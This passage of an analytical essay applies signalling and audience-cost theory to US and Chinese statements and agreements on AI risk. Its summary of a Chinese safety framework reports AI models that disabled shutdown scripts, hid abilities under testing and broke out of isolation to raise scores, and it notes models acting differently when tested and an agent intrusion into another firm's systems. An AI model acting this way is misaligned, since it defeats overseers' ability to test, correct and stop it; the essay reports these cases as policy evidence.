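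The promise does better if the race resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch rabbits alone. In Farrell and Rabin's version, applied to AI, each state gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 8. The promise is now self-committing, because a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 9 by doing the same and only 8 by racing. It is still not self-signalling, because a state that means to race also gains, from 7 to 8, if its rival believes the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that the promise would achieve nothing, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal. With these payoffs, though, the rival should hold back only if it is more than 87.5% sure that the promise is sincere, and words alone would rarely make it that sure.

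Statements about which agreement a state prefers are easier to believe. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, although it doesn't settle the disagreement if the other partner announces the fight. China's appeals to make rules through the United Nations and China's own new organisation in Shanghai are credible in the same way. They are good evidence of where Beijing wants countries to make the rules, but not of how much it fears AI.

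### Three questions to ask of an official text

The theory gives an observer three things to check in a government's statement. The first is the audience, which determines what the government gains if people believe the statement. The second is how specific the wording is. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that listeners can verify at the other, and specific claims lie closer to the verifiable end. The third is whether the wording is new, because officials tend to repeat an established phrase whatever they privately think.

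Three Chinese texts from 2026 have attracted particular attention. Xi gave a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July and spoke at the White House on 24 September. Between the two speeches, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the third version of a framework for managing AI risks.

Xi's audience in Shanghai included foreign heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). PBS reported that an analyst at the conference said the speech could be seen as a signal that China would be a reliable partner for developing countries. Such an audience rewards a government for sounding responsible, whether or not that government is worried about AI risk.

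At the White House, Xi spoke beside Trump, who had just posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and had told the United Nations that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control it. Xi could therefore offer to cooperate on controlling AI with little risk that Trump would ask for much in return. The offer would have been more informative if Xi had made it to a president likely to accept.

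TC260 wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* mainly for Chinese companies, officials and users, and it contains guidance for people who develop, deploy, run and use AI systems. A government that wasn't worried about AI risk would have less to gain from seeming worried to these readers than to foreign ones.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the Shanghai speech, Xi was more specific about aid than about safety. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. On safety, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but he gave no such figures and named no agency, deadline or danger threshold. Directly after the sentence on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching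 the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about American technology restrictions. MIRI's memo quotes the sentence on human control but omits the one that follows it.

The White House remarks were even vaguer. Xi said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A government could say this whether it fears losing control of AI or is confident of keeping it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

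Vague slogans can mislead even specialists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* found a hint of concern about loss of control in a 2025 essay on national security, because its author repeated the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". But Sheehan (2024) had concluded in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that leaders who used this phrase in earlier years mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

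TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that models help to improve themselves, and that people should be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human control. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities once they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores. Experts can check these claims against published incidents.

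But a state can know a danger in detail and still be unwilling to make sacrifices to avoid it. TC260 also called the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority", and it included foreign export controls in its list of AI safety risks. MIRI's summary of the framework leaves out both points.

Sheehan found that an expert committee of China's science ministry called for AI to be "always under human control" in September 2021. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang did so at the Shanghai conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. After Xi's two speeches in 2026, the phrase appeared again in China's account of his November talks with Trump, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). By then, an official would have drawn more attention by omitting the phrase than by using it.

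China had also warned about "loss of control" before July. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, made preventing it a principle of the second framework in September 2025. MIRI also quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". That is more concrete than anything Xi said about control in either speech. Xi mainly added his rank, which matters because Chinese officials take direction from his words.

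The framework shows a clearer change. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version, from 2024, said only that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before this. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted that version as showing growing concern about loss of control. In the third, TC260 treats self-acceleration as already under way.

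Repeating the phrase about human control is about as uninformative as signing the Bletchley Declaration, because nearly every government would do it. The passage on recursive self-improvement is somewhat better evidence of concern. If half of concerned governments and a third of unconcerned ones would have let a standards body publish it, an observer who was 30% confident that a government was concerned should become 39% confident. The estimate for unconcerned governments may be too low, because American AI companies were discussing self-improvement openly in 2026, and a competent committee revising a list of risks would probably have included it without prompting from worried leaders.

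TC260's framework also repeats parts of Xi's speech, so an observer should count that material once as evidence. Its opening sentence uses a string of his phrases, including those on intelligent connectivity and human-machine collaboration, and one of its principles repeats his list of legal, monitoring, warning and emergency systems. Xi did not mention recursive self-improvement, so the framework's passage on it adds some evidence.

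### Do texts written for officials at home say more?

Many analysts give more weight to what a government tells its own officials than to what it tells foreigners. Signalling theory supports this, because a government needs its officials to act on what it tells them, and exaggerating a danger would waste their effort. It would lose nothing comparable by exaggerating to foreign guests at a conference.

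MIRI's memo looks weaker by this standard. Of its thirteen entries, only the one on Framework 3.0 comes from guidance to Chinese companies and officials. Most of the others come from speeches to foreign audiences, diplomatic documents or international agreements, and the last four quote scholars.

The reply is that Beijing writes its domestic texts for foreign readers too. Framework 3.0 was published with a full English version, which starts on page 49 of the same volume, and MIRI's quotation comes from that page. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, promoted the framework to English readers within days of its release. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in China's official science newspaper, the first framework, from 2024, was closely tied to Xi's international initiative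 on AI governance.

A domestic text can still be informative when foreigners read it too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker's message to the first either less credible or more credible. Suppose that officials respond to a warning by working harder on safety. A concerned government values this work at 5, while an unconcerned one loses 5 because the work slows its industry. If only officials read the warning, an unconcerned government has no reason to issue it. If foreigners also read it, and impressing them is worth 10, an unconcerned government gains 5 by issuing it, so the warning is no longer informative. If impressing them is worth only 2, an unconcerned government would lose 3 by issuing the warning, so the warning still indicates concern.

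A technical framework probably impresses fewer foreigners than a speech by Xi, so in that respect it is better evidence of concern. But if officials can ignore the framework's guidance, an unconcerned government loses little by misdirecting them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the Cyberspace Administration has been slow to issue new binding laws and has used yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence. An agency with that motive would publish a new version listing new risks even if its leaders weren't worried.

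Domestic texts are worth reading mainly because they differ from one another, while speeches to foreigners nearly all contain the same message. In July 2024 a major meeting of the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and listed it near food safety, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public. However, a later official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but none of the extreme risks that worry Western researchers. An article in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, came closer to those risks by calling for research into "frontier safety technology".

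Other domestic texts are evidence against strong concern. A report from a state-affiliated think tank accepted that AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The day before TC260 released its framework, the minister of state security warned in a government outlet that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Fear of American models is as much a reason to catch up as to slow down.

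### Public and private messages

Farrell and Gibbons's idea of discipline shows how governments can be more honest in public than in private, although diplomats often assume the reverse because governments in private are not performing for anyone. Suppose any government that professes concern gains 10 if a rival believes it, but investors at home would respond to the same words by cutting funding for AI, a loss of 6 for a concerned government and 14 for an unconcerned one. Both types would profess concern when speaking privately to the rival and deny it when speaking privately to investors. In public, both audiences hear the same words, so a concerned government gains 4 by professing concern and an unconcerned one loses 4. The statement is therefore honest, because only a concerned government would make it.

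Xi's Shanghai speech reached listeners at home, because state television devoted a programme to it the next day, according to Fudan University. But it gave investors little reason to worry, since Xi praised an AI industry worth at least a trillion yuan and promised that AI would gallop "with both speed and stability". A public warning that sent Chinese technology shares down would be better evidence of concern.

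Historical research suggests that receivers pay attention to private messages. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to compare how Soviet words and actions changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements had more effect than public ones, which were noisier, and material actions had more effect than either. The study measured what persuaded American officials, which may differ from what was true. Russia's private warning to Germany in July 1914, for example, was true but persuaded almost nobody.

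Outsiders judging a state's concern about AI rarely see private messages. They usually see a readout, which is one government's public summary of a closed meeting. China's readout of the September talks attributes to Xi the view that AI "must be kept under human control", almost exactly what he had said in public. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the readout also quotes Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Trump's post that morning had claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI alone. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, so outsiders knew what both leaders had said in private mainly from what China had chosen to publish.

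## When does a public promise tie a state's hands?

A state ties its hands when it makes a commitment that will harm it only if it breaks it, which gives a rival some reason to believe the commitment. Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s, when the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war over its interests abroad, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. The harm from breaking a commitment is usually an audience cost, the political damage that a leader suffers at home or abroad for going back on a public commitment.

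### Fearon's model

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands with sinking costs, in which a state pays at once for something, such as mobilising troops, and never gets the money back. The model is about threats to fight, not promises to hold back on AI, but almost all later work on costly signals between states builds on it. A defender holds a prize that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows how much it values the prize. The players move in this order:

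1. The defender learns how much it values the prize.
2. The defender chooses how large a signal to send.
3. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or gives way.

The defender incurs a sunk cost at step 2 whatever happens afterwards, but it incurs an audience cost only if it gives way at step 4.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) restates the model and gives numerical examples. In one example, with payoffs multiplied by ten, a resolved defender values the prize at 30 and an unresolved one at 8. Either would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 15, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 3 on average to a resolved defender and −10.2 to an unresolved one, while giving way is worth 0 to both. Challengers value the prize at anything from 0 to 15 and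 would win 40% of the time, and fighting would reduce their payoff by 4. A challenger certain that the defender will fight attacks only if it values the prize at more than 10, as one in three do.

Suppose first that defenders can signal only by sinking costs. An unresolved defender that was mistaken for a resolved one would keep its prize two-thirds of the time, which is worth 5.3 to it. A resolved defender therefore spends 5.3, so that an unresolved one gains nothing by copying it.

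Now suppose that defenders can instead make a public vow to fight, and that they lose 12 if they abandon it. Once an unresolved defender has made the vow, it would rather fight and lose 10.2 than give way and lose 12. It still gains from making the vow, because deterring two challengers in three outweighs its losses from fighting the others. Both types therefore make the vow and keep it.

Fearon finds that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then give way. He also finds that they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. If 30% of defenders are resolved, the average defender in the example gets 7.7 by tying its hands and 4.7 by sinking costs. But the chance of war is 33% with tied hands and 10% with sunk costs, because unresolved defenders who have tied their hands fight too.

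The vow in this example is credible, but it reveals nothing about the defender's type. A challenger should believe that the defender will fight but still be only 30% confident that it is resolved. A promise on AI would work the same way if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. Even an unconcerned government would keep it, so a rival could rely on the promise without learning whether the government feared AI.

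A vow can also separate resolved defenders from unresolved ones. If challengers valued the prize at up to 25, 60% of them would attack even a defender that was sure to fight. An unresolved defender would then lose about 3 on average by making the vow, so only resolved defenders would make it. The penalty is 12 in both versions, so an observer can't tell from the penalty's size alone whether a promise shows which type a state is.

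### Why states bluff after all

Governments do bluff, and Fearon recognised that the model didn't explain why. One explanation is that real audience costs are too small to prevent bluffing. Sawada and colleagues show that bluffing returns when a defender can't create a large enough audience cost. When challengers in the example value the prize at up to 15, the outcomes are as follows.

| Cost of abandoning the vow | Unresolved defenders who make it | What they do if attacked | Challenger's confidence that a defender who made the vow is resolved | Chance of war |
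|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | All | Fight | 30% | 33% |
| **2** | 40% | Give way | 52% | 24% |
| **0.5** | All | Give way | 30% | 27% |

A cost of 2 makes the vow some evidence of resolve, because most unresolved defenders don't risk making it. A cost of 0.5 deters no defender from making the vow, so the vow is as uninformative as cheap talk. Even these small costs lead to more war than sunk costs do, because challengers who suspect a bluff sometimes attack a defender that meant its vow.

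Another explanation is that few real acts involve only one kind of cost. Quek notes that Fearon wrote that there were "few examples of the pure case" of sinking costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled mobilisation, which both sinks costs and ties hands because it costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely. Slantchev found that some states bluff in equilibrium, mobilising in the hope that the other side will give way and backing down if it doesn't.

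Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give an example in which mobilising makes a state willing to fight. A weak state loses 10 by backing down and 15 by fighting a strong opponent, so its threat to fight is not credible. Mobilising lowers its payoff by 7 whether or not it fights, but improves the result of a war by 10. Backing down would then leave it with −17 and fighting with −12, so it would fight. Mobilising also makes war worse for the opponent, which may then back down. But a state unsure of its opponent's strength may mobilise too little and end up in a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

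Actions on AI can mix costs in a similar way. A government that sets up a licensing agency for advanced models has to pay its staff whatever happens, and it also employs officials who would object if it later ignored the rules. Other actions can make a promise harder to keep. Safety research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, so the government that paid for it may be more tempted to race.

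### Who would punish a broken AI promise?

A promise to hold back is an assurance, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that assurances are harder to make credible than threats. Most research on audience costs is about threats. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to defend a country against invasion and then did nothing. Respondents reacted very unfavourably, and 72% of those who disapproved gave the president's inconsistency as their reason.

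Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended the experiment to assurances in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They told some respondents that the president had threatened to send troops and then backed out, and others that the president had promised to stay out of the conflict and then sent troops anyway. Each of the six groups had about 370 people. The president lost support for breaking either commitment, but lost less for breaking the promise to stay out.

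A promise not to build a dangerous AI system resembles the promise to stay out, so an American president who broke one might expect a fairly mild reaction, and a good excuse would make it milder. In the same experiment, the president lost less support after explaining that new information had prompted the change of policy, although this excuse helped less with a broken promise than with a broken threat. The obvious excuse for breaking an AI promise would be intelligence that a rival was cheating.

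The public may also care more about the policy than about the promise. Chaudoin found in *Promises or policies?* that people who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only people with no opinion on trade cared about the inconsistency. If the same holds for AI, voters who fear the technology would punish a government for racing whether or not it had promised to hold back, and voters who want to beat China would forgive the breach. The promise would then add little to the political penalty for racing.

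Partisanship may matter less than expected. *Is there a Trump effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump for making threats and then backing down.

Historians and political scientists have found much weaker evidence in real crises. Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no sign that audience costs had mattered. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found none in any crisis since 1945. They argued that leaders avoid clear threats to keep their options open, and that the public cares about the substance of policy and the country's honour, whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat. The records of the Berlin crisis also count against the theory, because public statements persuaded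 less than private ones. If public statements bound leaders, they should have persuaded more.

Defenders of the theory reply that large audience costs are hard to observe because they deter leaders from making threats they might have to withdraw. The leaders who do back down are therefore mostly those who lose little by it. This is a good reason not to treat the historical record as proof that audience costs don't exist, but it doesn't show that they are large. Sawada and colleagues judge that there is only thin evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader.

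Snyder and Borghard's point about vagueness applies to AI. Xi called in Shanghai for measures against loss of control, but he did not say what China would do or refrain from doing, so no audience could catch him breaking a promise. American statements are often just as vague.

#### Audience costs in a one-party state

Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies can tie their hands more easily than autocracies because voters can remove a leader. Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), arguing that an autocrat also risks punishment for backing down if powerful insiders disapprove of it and can act together against the leader, and if foreigners can see that they might. One-party states usually meet these conditions, and Weeks found that their threats were about as effective as those of democracies. Threats from regimes built around one person were less effective, since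 the leader controls the insiders who would have to impose the punishment. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later found that democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states, which may mean that audience costs matter little anywhere.

Xi has concentrated power since Weeks wrote, and he abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. Foreign observers can't easily see who in the Communist Party could punish him for a broken promise, or whether anyone would want to. The scientists who have warned of catastrophe are the insiders most likely to object to a broken AI promise, but they don't choose the party's leader.

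The Chinese public can still punish its government for backing down. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), argued that Beijing signals resolve by allowing protests against foreign countries. Protests are risky because they may turn against the government, and once they begin, it is harder to stop them or to concede to the foreign country. Beijing allowed protests in 1999 after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. It prevented them in 2001 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, which left it free to compromise.

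In these protests, nationalists punish leaders for yielding to foreigners. A Chinese leader who broke a promise to limit AI would be defying foreigners, and nationalists might well approve. They would be more likely to object if Beijing kept its promise while the United States broke the same one. The kind of audience cost Weiss found evidence for therefore makes Chinese threats more believable, but it does little to make Chinese promises of restraint more believable.

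Public statements can also make it harder for an American president to accept restraint. In September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting global control of AI, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. If Trump's supporters punish inconsistency, they would punish him for accepting strict limits.

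The rival government is the most likely to punish a state that breaks a promise about AI. It could resume racing, tighten export controls or refuse further agreements, and other governments could trust the offender less. These penalties don't depend on elections, so they can bind China as well as the United States. But if the rival is already racing, it has little restraint left to withdraw as punishment.

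### Why a breach must be visible

A leader who backs down in a military crisis does so in front of the world. A government that breaks a promise about AI may do so inside a data centre, where neither its voters nor its rival can see. The penalty then has to be multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the breach:

expected cost of breaking the promise = penalty × chance of detection

Suppose that breaking a promise to hold back is worth 10 to an unconcerned government, and that the penalty is 20. If every breach were detected, the government would keep its promise. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 6, so it breaks the promise. Deterring it would take a chance of detection above 50%, or a penalty above about 33. A concerned government is easier to deter. If it values the added safety at 8, as in the example of the testing law, it gains only 2 by breaking the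 promise, so the expected penalty of 6 is enough to deter it.

The chance of detection also affects which governments make the promise. Suppose that being believed is worth 8 to either government. At a 30% chance of detection, an unconcerned government gets 10 by racing openly and 12 by promising to hold back and secretly racing (8 + 10 − 6). Both it and a concerned government therefore make the promise, so an observer learns nothing from it. Above a 40% chance, cheating is worth less than racing openly, so only concerned governments promise. If some governments leave a treaty when negotiators add inspections, staying in it may therefore be better evidence of concern.

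Years of observation can partly make up for poor detection. If unconcerned governments cheat every year and have a 30% chance of being caught each time, an observer who starts 30% confident that a government is concerned should be 38% confident after one year without a discovery and 72% after five. This calculation assumes that the chance of discovery is independent each year. A government that has found a good hiding place may escape detection every year, and its clean record would be much weaker evidence of concern.

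The audience expected to punish a breach also has to see it. A rival's intelligence agency might discover a secret training run but be unable to publish the evidence without exposing its sources. The rival could still retaliate, but the offender's voters would hear only the rival's accusation and their own government's denial.

Governments can make a broken promise more likely to be detected through verification, which lets outsiders check whether a state is keeping its word. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that American and Soviet arms control succeeded without waiting for trust, because each side could check on the other through seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University, accepts that a safety pledge without outside checks does little to reassure Washington, "however sincere it may be". Dario Amodei, the head of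 Anthropic, made a similar case to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building systems for governments to verify each other's commitments.

Dong describes how such checks might work. Computer systems can record which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that shows signs of any later alteration. Cryptography can then prove to an outside party that an event took place without revealing the model. This would answer one of the main objections to inspection, that it would expose trade secrets.

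But a tamper-evident record covers only the machines that keep one, so it can't rule out a hidden project elsewhere. Dong also points out that models may behave differently when they detect a test, and that developers update models quickly. A safety certificate can therefore go out of date sooner than a missile count, so checks on AI would have to be continuous.

### Three agreements between the United States and China

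Washington and Beijing have made several joint commitments on AI. Whether any of them ties a government's hands depends on what would count as a breach, who would see it and who would punish it.

#### Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Giving software the power to launch a missile by itself would be a clear breach, but a system that detected an attack, recommended a response and gave an officer two minutes to approve it would arguably comply. The United States' 2022 nuclear policy had gone further by also requiring human involvement in the steps that inform the president's decision.

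If a state broke a promise about the software that controls its nuclear missiles, hardly anyone outside its nuclear command would know. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not what software controls the missiles. Others might learn of the breach only through a leak or in a war.

The other country would do most of the punishing, and its response could be severe, such as putting its own forces on higher alert. But if the chance of detection were 1%, even a penalty of 500 would mean an expected penalty of only 5. Biden also left office two months later. His successor had made no such promise, so American voters had little reason to hold him to Biden's.

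Both governments will probably keep this commitment anyway, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk, though it is useful as a shared statement of a rule. A government that thought losing control of AI was a fantasy could still want to keep its nuclear weapons under its own command.

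#### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

The agreement that followed Xi's visit to Washington contained one promise with a date. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. Missing the date would be a plain breach, visible to anyone who followed the news. But few people outside the two governments would punish a delay, and holding the meeting reveals very little about either state's concern, because it takes little more than some officials' time.

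The channel for reporting incidents could matter more, but its terms are much less clear. Berkowitz noted that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an incident could say it wasn't serious enough to report. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the channel would have covered an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

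The other government would notice a breach only if it learned of the incident from another source, perhaps spies, journalists or the victims. Incidents inside a secret military project would be the hardest to discover and probably the most important to report. The other government could retaliate by withholding its own reports, but that would make both countries less safe, so the threat is not very convincing.

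The two governments could make the channel more binding by agreeing in advance on exactly what each must report. Sawada and colleagues studied a related idea, in which a state commits to a rule for signalling before it knows what it will have to reveal. The signal can then be informative even if sending it requires little sacrifice, because the state can no longer choose whichever signal suits it. They suggest that laws or automatic systems could enforce such a rule. For AI, each country might pass a law requiring a monthly notice, even when there is nothing to report. A missing notice would be a visible breach, but a false one would still be hard to detect, so the arrangement would depend on the notices being written by officials independent enough to refuse to lie.

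#### The Shenzhen talks, November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump said the two sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account repeated its usual phrase about human control.

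Without a text, nobody can say what would count as a breach. "Involved" might mean that a person approves every target, or only that a person switches the weapon on. Even with a precise definition, outsiders would struggle to check compliance. They could recover a drone from a battlefield, but the wreckage would rarely show whether someone had approved the strike.

The promise also lacks an audience. Slantchev notes that a state has to tie its hands in a way that the other side can see and understand. Here an American official described a promise by both countries, and Beijing can say that it never made one. Chinese citizens and officials have no published commitment to judge their government by. Americans have only the word of a Treasury secretary, who doesn't command the armed forces.

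An unwritten promise can sometimes bind a leader. Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that a secret assurance to an adversary can be a costly signal, because the adversary could reveal it to the leader's opponents at home. This works only if exposure would hurt the leader. Bessent made the Shenzhen agreement public almost at once, and keeping humans involved in military decisions is hardly controversial in China, where officials have repeated the general principle for years. Xi would have taken a greater risk by privately agreeing to slow down a Chinese AI project, because nationalists at home might not have forgiven that concession.

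## What do costs already paid or promised show?

A government can give evidence of its concern by giving something up, even if it promises nothing. A sunk cost is money, time or advantage that a state gives up at once and never recovers, whatever it does afterwards. It doesn't commit the state to anything, since a state that has just lost a billion dollars has the same reasons to race as before. The loss can still be informative, because an observer can draw inferences about the state from its willingness to accept it.

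Burning money is the purest example of a sunk cost. A government that burned 9 units of money would lose the same amount whether or not it feared AI, so an observer would learn whether it was concerned only if being believed were worth more to a concerned government than to an unconcerned one. For example, a rival might agree to a joint slowdown if it believed the government was concerned. If that slowdown were worth 12 units to a concerned government and 7 to an unconcerned one, only the concerned government would burn the money. Similarly, resolved defenders in Fearon's model can outspend bluffers because they value the prize more.

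Sunk costs cannot show sincerity when an insincere government has more to gain from being believed, as in Patell and Guest's case of a United States about to acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI. Suppose a preventive attack would cost any American government 20, and an aggressive government that avoided the attack would also gain 50 by dominating its rivals. Appearing restrained is then worth 70 to an aggressive government but only 20 to a restrained one. A signal would have to cost more than 70 to deter the aggressive government from sending it, and a restrained government would rather suffer the attack than bear that cost.

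### Quek's four kinds of cost

Quek sorts signalling costs into four types by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on its later actions. Fearon's two mechanisms, sinking costs and tying hands, produce two of these types, which differ in both respects. Quek named the other two and was the first to test them.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
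|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | **Sunk cost:** holding back a finished AI model for three months | **Reducible cost:** handing over a deposit that comes back only if the state keeps its promise |
| **Sender pays later** | **Installment cost:** paying AI inspectors under a ten-year contract | **Tied hands:** making a public pledge, with a penalty for breaking it |

Many acts combine several of these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year.

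Installment costs are weaker evidence than sunk costs of the same size because a payment due in ten years hurts less today than an immediate one, and the sender may stop paying before then. Stopping is unlikely if it would cost more than continuing, as when a base is more expensive to dismantle than to maintain. But if a later government can cut the budget, the sender has to tie its hands in some other way to make the payments believable. A ten-year plan to fund AI inspectors, for example, would need a law or contract that made it painful to cancel.

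A reducible cost is one that the sender incurs at the start and recovers, wholly or partly, if it does what it said. In Quek's examples the sender is threatening war. A government that builds bomb shelters will suffer less if it fights, so the shelters make its threat more believable even though they don't help it win. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received that report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He received other alarming reports at the same time, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

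To show restraint, a state needs a cost that it recovers by holding back. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which a country hands over assets that it will forfeit if it breaks its commitment. The earlier example of a promise to hold back on AI shows the advantage of escrow. Racing was worth 10 to an unconcerned government and 2 to a concerned one, and being believed was worth 8 to either. Suppose outsiders detect every breach, and each government can either race openly or promise to hold back and leave a deposit of 9.

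| | Race openly | Leave the deposit and hold back | Leave the deposit and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned government** | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| **Unconcerned government** | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The concerned government makes the deposit and gets it back. The unconcerned one does better by racing openly, so the deposit distinguishes the two without the concerned government losing any money. Burning money can't distinguish them here, because both governments would burn up to 8 to be believed and neither would burn more. Like a promise, however, the deposit depends on outsiders detecting breaches. If they detected only 30%, it would have to exceed about 27. Patell and Guest also doubt that any deposit could outweigh the gains from dominating the world, and note that such schemes have little precedent.

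### How people react to each kind of cost

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the cost and could not recover it whatever X did. In the reducible version, X would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. Participants, about 140 in each of the twelve groups, rated how likely X was to carry out the threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

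| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost, a high reducible cost and tightly tied hands each clearly made the threat more believable. The evidence for installment costs is weak, because the difference between 4.00 and 4.35 could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that people discount payments a sender has yet to make. Only reducible costs made a difference at the low level.

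Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row. Everyone in the first column read about a threat that cost nothing, so only the wording of the question can explain why the averages there range from 3.11 to 4.45. For every kind of cost except the reducible one, raising the cost from 0 to 10 had a smaller effect than this gap. The result for reducible costs also has a simple explanation, which is that X would lose its money unless it carried out the threat, so respondents could believe the threat without concluding anything about how determined X had been before making it.

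#### Half-hearted signals

A cost of 2 did not increase credibility when it was a sunk cost, an installment cost or a penalty for backing down. Fearon had suspected this, because a state that pays a little when it could have paid a lot may reveal that it isn't determined enough to pay a lot. Average credibility was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small sacrifice is no better than none, but leaves open whether it is worse.

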